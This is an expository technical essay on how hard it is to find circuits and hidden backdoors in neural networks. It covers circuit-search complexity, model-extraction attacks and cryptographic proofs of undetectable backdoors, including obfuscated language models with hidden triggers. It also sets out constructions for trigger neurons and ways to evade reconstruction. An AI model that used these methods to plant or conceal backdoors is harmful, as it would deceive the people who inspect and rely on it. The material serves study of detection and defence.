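In an earlier paper, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, proved that finding a minimum sufficient set is NP-hard. Their proof reduces the problem of finding *k* people who are all friends with one another to this one. The network has one input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each friendship and one output neuron. These weights make the reduction work:

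- The input *x* is 0 or 1.
- Each person neuron computes *p* = ReLU(*x*).
- The neuron for a friendship between persons *i* and *j* computes ReLU(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ − 1), which is 1 only if *x* = 1 and both person neurons are still in place.
- The output is 1 if the friendship neurons add up to at least *k*(*k* − 1)/2, the number of pairs among *k* people, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose A, B and C are all friends, D is friends only with C, and *k* = 3. The network has 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10 neurons. On the input 1, all four friendship neurons are active and the output is 1. The output needs only three of them, so we can remove the neurons for D and for D's friendship with C, which leaves 8. Any other choice of three friendships involves all four people, so it needs 9 neurons.

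In general, keeping the output at 1 requires *k*(*k* − 1)/2 friendship neurons. A set of *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + *k* + 2 neurons then has room for only *k* people, and *k* people have that many friendships only if they are all friends with each other. A sufficient set of this size therefore exists exactly when such a group does. If there are too few friendships for the full network to output 1, no such group exists. On the input 0, the output is 0 whichever neurons we remove, so the same proof covers all inputs.

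Adolfi and colleagues wrote the earlier paper partly in response to cognitive scientists who hoped that networks would be easier to reverse-engineer than brains because every part can be inspected. As with the network built from a 3-SAT formula, knowing what every neuron stands for does not make the search efficient.

The network in the proof has four layers, one input and one output, and when *k* is small, so are its weights, its biases and the set we are looking for. One can still find a small set by trying every combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly, reaching about 2.6 × 10²³ for 10 neurons chosen from 1,000. The running time of a *fixed-parameter tractable* algorithm could grow steeply with small quantities such as the size of the set, but only polynomially with the size of the network. An algorithm that took 2¹⁰ × 1,000² steps, for example, would need only about a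 billion. The parameterised results in the table rule out a fixed-parameter tractable algorithm for this problem, under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.

Requiring the set to work on all inputs adds a second search, as it does for backdoor patches. The one-input version is in NP, so one can efficiently translate it into a satisfiability problem and use well-developed solvers. The all-inputs version has no such translation unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

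### An efficient search with a weaker answer

A *quasi-minimal* sufficient set comes with at least one known neuron whose removal changes the output. The other neurons in the set may or may not matter. Adolfi and colleagues showed that a binary search finds such a set efficiently for one input:

1. Put the *n* neurons in any order, and let *S*ᵢ be the network without the first *i* of them. *S*₀ is the full network, which gives the right output. *S*ₙ has no neurons left, and the search requires that it give a wrong one.
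2. Test the network halfway between these two. If its output is right, it replaces *S*₀ as the lower end of the search. If it is wrong, it replaces *S*ₙ as the upper end.
3. Keep halving the gap until the two ends are neighbours. The lower one gives the right output, the upper one does not, and they differ by a single neuron.

The search works even if the output switches between right and wrong many times along the chain. The output is always right at the lower end of the range being searched and wrong at the upper end, so at least one switch lies between them. With a million neurons, the search takes about 20 runs of the network.

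A toy network in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how little this can achieve. The network has two 0-or-1 inputs and six parts, and it outputs 1 when an odd number of the parts are 1. Part *v*₁ copies *x*₂. Parts *v*₂ and *v*₃ both copy *x*₁, so they cancel. Parts *v*₄ and *v*₅ are both 1 when exactly one input is 1, so they cancel too, and *v*₆ is always 0. The network therefore outputs *x*₂, and *v*₁ alone is enough to compute that.

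Suppose we run the binary search on this network, test each candidate on all four inputs, and remove parts from *v*₁ upwards. Without the first three parts, the output is always 0, which is wrong. The output is also wrong when only *v*₁ is removed. The search therefore keeps all six parts, though it correctly identifies *v*₁ as critical. If we remove parts from *v*₆ downwards instead, the search keeps *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ and identifies *v*₃ as critical, although *v*₃ only cancels *v*₂.

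Hadad and colleagues use the same network to separate four grades of minimality:

| Grade | Guarantee | Example | Tests for *n* parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one part breaks it | *v*₁ to *v*₅ | About log₂ *n* |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ | Up to about *n*² |
| Minimal | Removing any combination of parts breaks it | *v*₂, *v*₄ | *n*, if adding parts never breaks a sufficient set |
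| Minimum | No sufficient set is smaller | *v*₁ | No efficient method in general |

This network has five minimal sets. One is *v*₁ alone, and the other four are the pairs that take one part from *v*₂ and *v*₃ and the other from *v*₄ and *v*₅. No part belongs to all five, so no one circuit can be singled out as responsible. By contrast, the input entries that settle a network's output everywhere have only one minimal set. A similar problem arises in practice. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), different analyses can yield different circuits for the same behaviour of a language model, and this is perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery.

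### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues use the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that a circuit, which is a subnetwork, matches the full network throughout a region of inputs. They join the two into one larger network with a shared input, and use the verifier to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. Their search tries each component in turn and removes it only if the verifier can prove that the rest still match. They compared this with the same search using ordinary tests on three images, then checked what share of the resulting circuits matched the full network throughout the region around those images.

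| Network | Components | Ordinary tests: time | Size | Share that match | Verifier: time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 0.3 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 0.1 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 0.2 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |

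A filter is a pattern detector that an image network applies across the whole picture. The verifier's circuits all match by construction. They are only slightly larger than the others, but took thousands of times longer to find. The regions are also small. For the digits, each pixel can change by at most 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this limit to 0.05, the average circuit grew to about 29 of the 31 neurons, and the search took 1,700 seconds. A guarantee that covers more inputs can therefore result in a circuit hardly simpler than the network.

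The table's results concern changes to the input. Hadad and colleagues also study a stricter test, in which the circuit's output must stay close to the network's for every combination of values the removed components could take within a given range. Adding components to a set that passes this test never makes it fail, because the values the added components take were already among those allowed. A component that cannot be removed now therefore cannot be removed after others are gone, so a single pass through the components gives a minimal set.

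The stricter test also gives a lower bound on the size of the minimum set. Suppose that removing component *a* breaks the network, and so does removing *b* and *c* together. Every sufficient set must then contain *a* and at least one of *b* and *c*, so it has at least two components. For the digit network, Hadad and colleagues listed groups of up to three components whose removal breaks the network, then computed the smallest set that includes at least one component from each group. Some of the circuits from the one-pass search were exactly this size, which proves that they were the smallest possible. Computing the smallest overlapping set is itself NP-hard, though existing solvers can often do it.

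Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a different guarantee that works on larger networks, including the language model GPT-2 Small. Circuit discovery starts from a set of examples of the behaviour, and swapping a few examples for equivalent ones can change the result. Their method makes 1,000 random subsets of the examples by deleting each example with probability *p*, and runs an ordinary search on each subset. It keeps a component only if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, with a margin for sampling error. With 99.9% confidence, its decisions about which components are clearly in or out then remain the same after up to

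*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*⌋

insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples. The brackets mean rounding down. With their usual settings for images, *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers only one change. Larger sets of examples allow up to 59. Reusing intermediate results keeps the total running time to about 2.4 times that of a single ordinary search.

On a task in which GPT-2 Small has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to, the certified circuit kept 12.9% of the connections between components, compared with 30% for the ordinary method. Both circuits got every answer right. But certification guarantees only that the circuit is stable, and a stable circuit can still differ from the network. On a set of difficult photographs, the full image network ResNet-101 was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time,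 so the circuits must have disagreed with the network on at least 87% of the photographs. Anani and colleagues see this as evidence that the circuits capture the concept better, but they tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, and a circuit that gave that class as its answer to every picture would score 100% on this test.

### What a heuristic can miss

Most practitioners use heuristics to find an approximate answer rather than a provably minimum circuit. Arthur Conmy and colleagues' program ACDC, for example, tests components one at a time and removes each one if doing so has a small enough effect on the behaviour. Newer methods try to avoid testing components separately. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes one called CircuitLasso. The computation it requires grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in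 the model.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that because ACDC runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the problems they proved hard, but that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal sets. This would explain why such methods often give interesting results but return circuits with superfluous parts. That is acceptable for many purposes. A researcher who wants to know roughly how a model does arithmetic, for example, loses little if the circuit is a third larger than necessary.

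Missing a component can be much more harmful. Suppose we search the example network for the circuit behind its ordinary behaviour, using the seven inputs other than (1, 1, 1). Removing *h*₃ doesn't change the output on any of them, so the search discards it and returns *h*₁ and *h*₂. This is the correct circuit for the ordinary behaviour, but it omits the only neuron that makes the network dangerous. The method of Anani and colleagues would also omit *h*₃, since no subset of these examples contains the trigger.

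Researchers can look for missed components by comparing the circuit with the full network on new inputs, but this misses any difference that doesn't show up on those inputs. In the digit experiments, the circuits found by ordinary tests lacked, on average, four neurons that the verified circuits contained. Those circuits had passed on all three test images, so the images could not reveal the missing neurons. A verifier can find such gaps, but only in networks small enough for it to handle.

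Another useful check is to delete the reported circuit from the network and see whether the behaviour goes away. If a network has two copies of a mechanism and either one is enough, a search that removes one component at a time can discard the first copy without changing the output, and then report only the second. Deleting the second copy from the full network would reveal the first, because the behaviour would remain. But this check also needs inputs on which the behaviour occurs. Given the input (1, 1, 1), a single patching experiment is enough to identify *h*₃, but someone who does not know the trigger has no run to copy activations from.

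## How much more do the weights reveal than running the network does?

How much more the weights reveal depends on the network. If it has a hidden trigger, reading the weights may quickly reveal what would take hundreds of billions of runs to discover, or it may reveal nothing useful. For some small ReLU networks without such a trigger, a tester can reconstruct the weights from inputs and outputs alone, so reading them directly saves work but reveals nothing new.

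### What queries cannot find

Suppose a network misbehaves only when its input contains one particular 40-bit string, and otherwise behaves exactly like a harmless network. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹², possible strings. A wrong guess rules out only the string guessed, so a tester who can only run the network needs about 5.5 × 10¹¹ tries on average. At 1,000 queries a second, that takes 17 years. Unlimited computing power between queries would not reduce the number of tries. This result needs no unproven assumption, unlike the hardness results for reading weights.

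A tester can do much better if wrong guesses leak information. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) studied a tester who has a list of *H* possible networks, one of which is the network under test. Each network has exactly one working trigger, which no other network on the list shares. If the tester learns only whether a trigger worked, as with the 40-bit string, finding the right one can take *H* − 1 queries, and accepting a 50% chance of success only halves that number.

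Many classifiers also show which class they chose when the trigger failed. Hwang and Seok constructed two families of networks that differ only in what these wrong labels give away. In the "fast" family, each wrong label reveals one binary digit of the network's number on the list, so a few queries identify it. The "slow" family contains a large group of networks from which an unlucky query eliminates only one. Hwang and Seok then trained image classifiers that behave in exactly these ways, which gives the following worst-case numbers of queries:

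| Possible networks | Fast family | Slow family | Either family, if the tester sees only hit or miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |

The number of queries grows with the logarithm of *H* in the fast family and in proportion to *H* in the slow one. Yet in both families the same triggers work on the same networks, and for any query, the same number of networks return each label. A tester therefore cannot tell from a backdoor's success rate how many queries it will take to find. An attacker who wants to resist testing can make every failed trigger look like an ordinary input, as in the 40-bit example.

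### Three ways to build in the same trigger

Whether white-box access helps depends on how the network tests for the string. The simplest test is a single neuron. For the five-bit string 10110, the neuron

ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ − *x*₅ − 2)

outputs 1 on that string and 0 on the other 31. Its weights are 1 where the string has a 1, and −1 where it has a 0. A 40-bit version spells out the whole string in 40 weights, and a reader can copy it down. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, note that white-box access gives a straightforward defence against any backdoor that stores its password openly like this.

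The network could instead compare a one-way function of the string with a stored number. A reader of the weights can then find the test, and even remove it from the network, but has to guess the string. Someone with their own copy of the network could guess a 40-bit string in about six days on average, at a million runs a second. Guessing a 128-bit string would be infeasible.

The attacker could also rewrite the whole network so that nobody can understand how it works. If the rewriting is good enough and the string is long enough, someone reading the weights cannot tell that there is a test. Kalavasis and colleagues base a theorem about undetectable backdoors on this possibility.

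### What obfuscation can hide

An *obfuscator* is an algorithm that rewrites a program to make it unintelligible without changing what it computes. In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, defined the ideal obfuscator by three conditions:

- *Functionality*: the new program computes the same function as the old one.
- *Polynomial slowdown*: the new program is at most polynomially larger and slower.
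- *Virtual black box*: anything one can efficiently compute from the new program, one can also efficiently compute with only black-box access to the old one.

An ideal obfuscator would rewrite a program so that reading its code reveals no more than running it. Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program, even if it has to hide only a single bit of information and has unlimited time to run.

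The proof uses the fact that one program can be the input to another. Program C outputs a secret number β when its input is a secret string α, and outputs 0 otherwise. Program D takes a program as its input, runs it on α and outputs 1 if the result is β. Anyone with the code of C, however scrambled, can feed it to D and get a 1. Someone who can only query the two programs will almost certainly never guess α, so they cannot tell C from a program that always outputs 0. The full proof merges C and D into one program, and needs further steps for Boolean circuits, because a circuit's input has a fixed length and the code of C may be too long.

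These programs are contrived, but they can be simple. If factoring is hard, for example, some are constant-depth threshold circuits, which are networks of perceptrons with a fixed number of layers. So some neural networks have weights that reveal more than queries do, no matter how anyone rewrites the weights.

Barak and colleagues also proposed weaker goals that their proof does not rule out, the most important of which is *indistinguishability obfuscation*. As Hsieh et al. (2025) define it, the obfuscator must run in polynomial time and preserve the circuit's function, and the obfuscated forms of any two Boolean circuits with the same size and function must be computationally indistinguishable. Kalavasis and colleagues extend this to neural networks by translating a network into a Boolean circuit, obfuscating the circuit and translating it back. If two networks of equal size compute the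 same function with different parts, a reader of the obfuscated version cannot tell which one it came from. The obfuscation therefore also hides which subnetwork carried out the computation in the original.

The definition covers only programs that behave identically, but a network with a trigger behaves differently from one without. A pseudorandom generator makes it possible to use the definition for such a pair. Suppose a network uses the generator to stretch 128 bits of its input into 256 bits, then compares the result with a stored number.

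1. If the stored number is truly random, almost certainly no input produces it. The test never succeeds, so the network computes the same function as one with no test. Once both are the same size, obfuscation makes them indistinguishable.
2. If the stored number is the generator's output on a secret string, that string is a trigger. But no efficient reader can tell such a number from a random one.

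An efficient reader therefore cannot tell the obfuscated network with a trigger from the obfuscated network with no test at all.

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, proved that such obfuscators exist if four problems are hard. The first concerns groups built from elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer could solve it. The second is solving a system of linear equations with small errors in every equation, and the third is solving one with larger errors in a small share of the equations. The fourth is distinguishing random bits from the output of a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. All four must be hard even for attackers whose running time grows somewhat faster than any polynomial.

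Indistinguishability obfuscation still takes a prohibitive amount of computation. *Idea* (2015), a benchmark of an early candidate, found it far from practical. Halevi, Halevi and colleagues (2017) had to leave out a protection against one kind of attack to make their obfuscator feasible, which limited it to programs that read each input bit only once. In 2026, PSE's *Machina iO*, a project to make the technique practical, still listed obfuscation of 64 bits or more as a goal for the year. Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical. An inspector who can watch the training may also be able to see the obfuscation happen.

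### Rebuilding the weights from queries

For many ReLU networks, a tester can recover the weights from queries alone. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, do this by finding the points where a neuron switches on or off. Between these points the output changes at a constant rate, and at each of them it has a kink. Take the network

*y* = 3 ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 1) + ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1)

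and suppose we can see only *y*. We can recover the first neuron as follows:

1. *Find a kink.* Keep *x*₂ at 0 and measure the slope of *y* at *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₁ = 1, using two nearby queries each time. The slopes are 1 and 7, so a neuron must switch somewhere in between. Repeatedly halving the interval leads to *x*₁ = 0.5.
2. *Measure the bend.* Crossing the kink changes the slope in the *x*₁ direction from 1 to 7 and the slope in the *x*₂ direction from 1 to −2. The other neuron does not switch here, so it has no effect on these changes. They are 6 and −3, so the neuron's weights are in the ratio 2 to −1.
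3. *Find the bias.* The neuron's sum is zero at the kink, (0.5, 0). With weights 2 and −1, the bias must be −1.
4. *Find the sign.* A neuron with weights −2 and 1 and bias 1 would produce the same bend, but would be active on the other side of it. To decide, move away from the kink without changing the other neuron's sum, whose weights we can find up to sign at its own kink. At (0.6, −0.1) the output is 2.4, while at (0.4, 0.1) it is 1.5, the same as at the kink. The neuron is active on the first side, so its weights are 2 and −1.

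Queries do not reveal the scale of a neuron's weights or the order of the neurons within a layer, but a copy can compute the same function without matching either.

In a deeper network, neurons in every layer cause kinks. Two kinks from the same first-layer neuron give the same weights, but kinks from deeper neurons give results that do not match, so Carlini and colleagues can discard the deeper ones. Once they know the first layer, they can compute its output for any input and treat the rest as a network with one layer fewer. Each further layer is harder because they can no longer set a neuron's inputs freely. About half of those inputs are zero at any given kink, so they need several kinks to recover all of one neuron's weights.

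The signs are also harder to find. In the general case, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs in a layer, or 2²⁵⁶ for 256 neurons. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues found a polynomial-time method. At a kink, they nudge the input in a direction that affects the chosen neuron much more than the others, then nudge it the opposite way. The output usually changes more on the side where the neuron is active. They repeated this at 200 points per neuron, used separate methods for the first and last hidden layers, and found all the signs in a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

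Choosing the inputs is essential. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite Blum and Rivest's proof that deciding whether even a three-neuron network fits a fixed list of inputs and outputs is NP-complete.

### How far reconstruction has got

The sign-recovery experiment started from weights already known up to sign. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) report in *Navigating the Deep* that earlier attacks could not in practice recover such weights beyond the third layer. They corrected two main errors in those attacks, including mistaking kinks from deeper layers for kinks in the layer under attack, and carried out the first complete polynomial-time attack on networks with eight hidden layers.

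Many services show only the chosen class, not the network's numerical outputs. The tester must then follow the boundary between two classes and look for places where it bends. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) gave the first polynomial-time attack of this kind and tested its parts on a network with about a million parameters, but left a full black-box version to future work. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, completed a full black-box attack on trained networks.

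| Attack | Hidden layers | What the tester sees | Queries | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 1 layer of 128 neurons | Exact output | 3 million | Error at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Layers of 40 and 20 neurons | Exact output | 370,000 | Error at most about 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 8 layers of 8 neurons | Exact output | 300 million | Relative error at most 3 × 10⁻⁵ on 75% of inputs |
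| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 4 layers of 16 neurons | Class only | 5.3 billion | Same class on 98.5% of random inputs |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 6 layers of 16 neurons | Class only | 106 billion | Same class on 99.9% of random inputs |

The first network has about 100,000 parameters, most of them in the connections from its 784 inputs. Depth is the main obstacle to the attack. When Liu and colleagues tried it on a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, errors built up from layer to layer and the attack stopped at the seventh.

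All these attacks assume that the tester knows the architecture, can input any real numbers and gets high-precision outputs. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) studies image networks whose architecture is unknown. A large language model is a much harder target because it has billions of weights and its users can enter only text.

### Neurons that almost never switch

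A tester cannot find a neuron's kink if the neuron never switches between on and off. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) showed in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that some neurons in deep trained networks take exponentially many queries to switch, so attacks that see only the class do not always run in polynomial time. If a neuron is always on, the tester can recover its combined effect with the next layer without finding its own weights. A copy can leave out a neuron that is always off, because it has no effect on the output.

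*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) compared ReLU with Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small number instead of turning them into zero, so they still affect the neuron's output. Even with some access to the network's internals, the paper's method recovered none of the neurons in the deepest hidden layer of its largest ReLU network, but it recovered between 51 and 57 with Leaky ReLU.

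A reconstruction can miss a neuron that is off on every input except a trigger, depending on which inputs the tester may use. The five-bit trigger neuron from earlier also switches on at *x*₁ = 10 with the other inputs at 0, so a tester who can enter any numbers will soon find its kink and can work out the trigger string from it. The same is true of the 40-bit version, so the figure of 5.5 × 10¹¹ tries assumes that the inputs can only be bits.

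An attacker can enforce this by adding neurons that limit each input to between 0 and 1, for example by computing ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1). Large positive inputs then count as 1 and negative ones as 0, so large random inputs activate the trigger neuron only about once in 10¹² tries. Reconstruction would almost certainly produce a copy without the neuron, and that copy would pass any ordinary comparison with the original. The attack on networks that output only the class missed neurons that were active far more often than the trigger neuron, on up to 1% of random inputs.

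If every neuron switches often enough for a tester to find it, and the tester gets exact outputs on any input, queries can uncover everything the weights would reveal. Obfuscating such a network would achieve little, because anyone could query the obfuscated version and rebuild a readable one. For the 128-neuron network in the table, having the weights saves three million queries. But rebuilding a network only gives the tester what someone with white-box access already has, and deciding whether some input makes the network misbehave is still NP-hard in general.

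## Can a backdoor be hidden from someone who reads every weight?

Cryptographers have proved that an attacker can backdoor some kinds of network so that no efficient inspector who reads every weight can tell them from honestly trained ones, provided that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard. For one kind of network, tampering is almost impossible to detect even with unlimited computing power. All these networks are unusual in some way, and none of the proofs covers a large language model that a company trains in the ordinary way and releases unchanged.

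### Two kinds of undetectability

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The bank can check the network's accuracy on past applications, but it also wants to know whether the company planted a backdoor. A backdoor would let the company use a secret key to alter any application slightly so that the network approves it, and the company could sell this service to applicants.

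Their definition compares two training procedures. The honest one produces a network. The tampered one produces a network and a key, and anyone with the key can turn an input into a nearby input that gets a different answer. Both procedures make random choices, so each has its own distribution of networks. The backdoor is undetectable if the two distributions are computationally indistinguishable. There are two main versions of this condition:

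- *Black-box undetectable*: the condition holds for inspectors who can only run the network.
- *White-box undetectable*: it holds even for inspectors who have the architecture and every weight.

If one-way functions exist, any classifier can be given a black-box undetectable backdoor. The proof uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a private key can sign a message but anyone can check the signature. The tampered network treats part of its input as a message and another part as a signature, and gives the attacker's chosen answer if the signature is valid. Without the private key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the tampered network differs from the original. Someone who reads the weights still can't efficiently find such an input, but may well notice that the network contains a signature check.

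The proofs of white-box undetectability start from problems that cryptographers believe to be hard on average. Kalavasis and colleagues explain why NP-hardness is not enough. An attacker could put a 3-SAT formula in the network and let any input that satisfies it act as the trigger. A trigger would then exist only if the formula is satisfiable, which is NP-hard to decide. But NP-hardness is about the worst case, and the attacker needs a way to generate formulas that defeat every efficient inspector nearly every time. Nobody has proved that this is possible with 3-SAT, even assuming that P ≠ NP.

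### A hidden direction in random weights

Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability for a training method called *random Fourier features*. The network has one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers from a bell curve. Training never changes them, and adjusts only the output layer. Each hidden neuron computes

cos(2π(*g* · *x* + *b*)),

where *x* is the input, *g* is the neuron's list of weights and *b* is a random bias. The product *g* · *x* is the usual weighted sum. The network adds up the cosines, with a trained weight for each, and answers "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative.

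A cosine of this form repeats each time *g* · *x* + *b* increases by 1, and changes sign each time it increases by ½. Suppose that for some secret list of numbers *s*, *g* · *s* is almost exactly a whole number plus ½ in every neuron. Adding *s* to any input then reverses the sign of every cosine, and therefore of the total, so the answer flips. For example, a neuron with *g* · *x* + *b* = 0.1 outputs 0.81. If *g* · *s* = 1.5, the altered input gives 1.6 and the neuron outputs −0.81.

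An inspector can treat each neuron's weights as the coordinates of a point. In a network without a backdoor, the points form a round cloud that is densest in the middle. In a backdoored network, they lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to *s*, a distribution cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are so close together that the average and spread of the points along *s* are almost the same as in a network without a backdoor. Anyone could find the layers in two dimensions by turning the picture until they appeared, but in hundreds of dimensions there are far too many directions to try.

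Telling the two clouds apart is a version of a problem called *Continuous Learning With Errors*. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues proved in 2021 that an efficient solution would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice. A lattice is the set of points you can reach from the origin by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some given vectors. Long vectors can combine into a short one. For instance, three times (7, 4) minus four times (5, 3) is (1, 0). In hundreds of dimensions, nobody knows an efficient way to find such short combinations in general. An inspector who could efficiently detect typical tampered networks could therefore use a quantum computer to solve even the hardest lattice problems of this kind. The NP-hardness results don't show that typical cases are as hard as the hardest ones.

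Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. The tampered weights vary slightly more than untampered weights would along a secret direction that involves only a few input entries. Moving an input along this direction increases the neurons' activity and so raises the output. Detecting the direction is a case of *sparse principal component analysis* (sparse PCA), the search for a direction of high variance that involves few coordinates.

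Sparse PCA is hard if a problem called *planted clique* is hard. Suppose there are a million people, and a coin flip decides whether each pair are friends. The largest group who are all friends will have fewer than 40 members. If someone secretly picks 500 people and makes them all friends, no known efficient method can reliably detect the planted group. Checking every possible group would reveal it, but would take far too long.

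In both constructions, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. The company in the example could therefore prove to the bank that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and the network could still have a backdoor. The bank would also need proof that the random numbers were generated honestly.

The proofs depend on the hidden layer keeping its initial weights. Goldwasser and colleagues left open how far these backdoors could survive if ordinary training later adjusted those weights. The cosine backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input both before and after the attacker alters it can subtract the original from the altered version to get *s* and use it on any other input.

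### Certifying robustness

A network is robust if small changes to an input never change its answer. Suppose a training method always produced robust networks, but an attacker had a white-box undetectable backdoor for it. Every input to a tampered network would then have a nearby input with a different answer. An efficient test that never certifies a non-robust network would have to reject nearly all the honest networks too, because otherwise it could distinguish them from the tampered ones and so detect the backdoor. This is stronger than the coNP-completeness of verification, which could be due to a few contrived networks.

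Random Fourier features are a poor example of this. Aaronson said in his talk that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa had pointed out technical issues with the paper, and that more work was needed to clarify the situation. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes one such issue, which it credits to Christ and Gunn. Someone without the key can efficiently do better than the key holder.

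A typical hidden weight is about 1 in size, so adding 1 to a single input entry changes *g* · *x* by about a full cycle of the cosine, and by a different amount in every neuron. The new total of the cosines is then usually about as likely to be positive as negative, so trying this on a few entries should be enough to change the answer. The key makes a larger change to the input. For an input with 10,000 entries, one choice of settings in the proof gives a key that changes 100 entries by about 2 each.

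The same shortcut must work on honest networks, because otherwise anyone could use it to tell which networks had the backdoor. The honest networks were therefore never robust, and the argument about certification does not apply to them. The proof that nobody can efficiently detect the tampering still holds, but the key lets its holder do nothing that others can't. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that someone with the key can fool a classifier with much smaller changes than those that naturally fool it, but this is not true of these networks.

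### Any network, if everyone obfuscates

Kalavasis and colleagues showed that developers can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor with any training method if they obfuscate the finished network before releasing it. Goldwasser and colleagues had considered this approach, but thought indistinguishability obfuscation was too weak to use directly, since it hides only the differences between programs that behave identically. Kalavasis and colleagues solved this problem with the pseudorandom generator described in the previous section.

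The backdoor also uses a digital signature, so seeing the trigger for one input does not help anyone make a trigger for another. The construction allows any training method, so the honest networks can be robust to begin with. The argument about certification then applies, and no efficient test can certify these networks after obfuscation without also certifying tampered ones.

The result extends to language models in theory. The trigger is a message hidden in an ordinary-looking prompt, and when it is present, a second, malicious model answers in place of the first. This extension also assumes that a suitable method for hiding messages in text exists.

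The main limitation is that honest developers must obfuscate their networks too. The proof only compares obfuscated networks with and without a trigger. Even without a trigger, an obfuscated network would not look like an ordinary one, because it has been translated into a Boolean circuit and back. Bogdanov and colleagues call such networks contrived and less natural than those in their own proof. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that developers have good reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But nobody can yet obfuscate a useful network in this way, and a bank could refuse to buy a network that looks obfuscated.

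### When the weights do not contain the answer

An inspector with unlimited time could detect all the white-box backdoors described so far. Such an inspector could search every direction for hidden layers, or try every seed of the generator. Bogdanov and colleagues proved in July 2026 that for some networks even this would not help. Their networks have to meet three conditions:

- The first layer turns the *n* input entries into *m* weighted sums, with *m* much smaller than *n*. Its weights are random numbers from a bell curve, and training never changes them.
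- The remaining layers can stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by a limited factor.
- The input entries are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The first condition has precedent, since random sums are a standard way to compress data while roughly preserving distances. The second condition is more restrictive. It allows Leaky ReLU but rules out ordinary ReLU neurons, which can shrink a distance to zero. It also requires each later layer to have at least as many neurons as the one before it. An ordinary classifier with ten possible answers therefore doesn't qualify, because its last layer would usually need to be smaller.

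The key is a pattern *z* of +1s and −1s. For a single sum with weights 0.9, −1.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the pattern (+1, +1, +1, −1) gives 0.9 − 1.3 + 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.1. Adding it to the input (5, 7, 2, 4) gives (6, 8, 3, 3), which changes all four entries but moves the sum only from −2.8 to −2.9. The later layers receive almost the same number, so the network's output hardly changes, and the two inputs are said to *collide*.

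None of the other 15 patterns brings this sum closer to zero. With 100 random weights there are 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, and the best one typically brings the sum to within about 10⁻²⁹ of zero. In a network with *m* sums, one pattern has to make all of them small at once, and the best pattern typically makes each sum about 2^(*n*/*m*) times smaller than usual. Networks without a planted backdoor contain such patterns too, but finding one that makes the sums even roughly as small is as hard as the lattice problems. The attacker avoids this search by choosing the pattern first and then drawing weights for which it makes every sum small.

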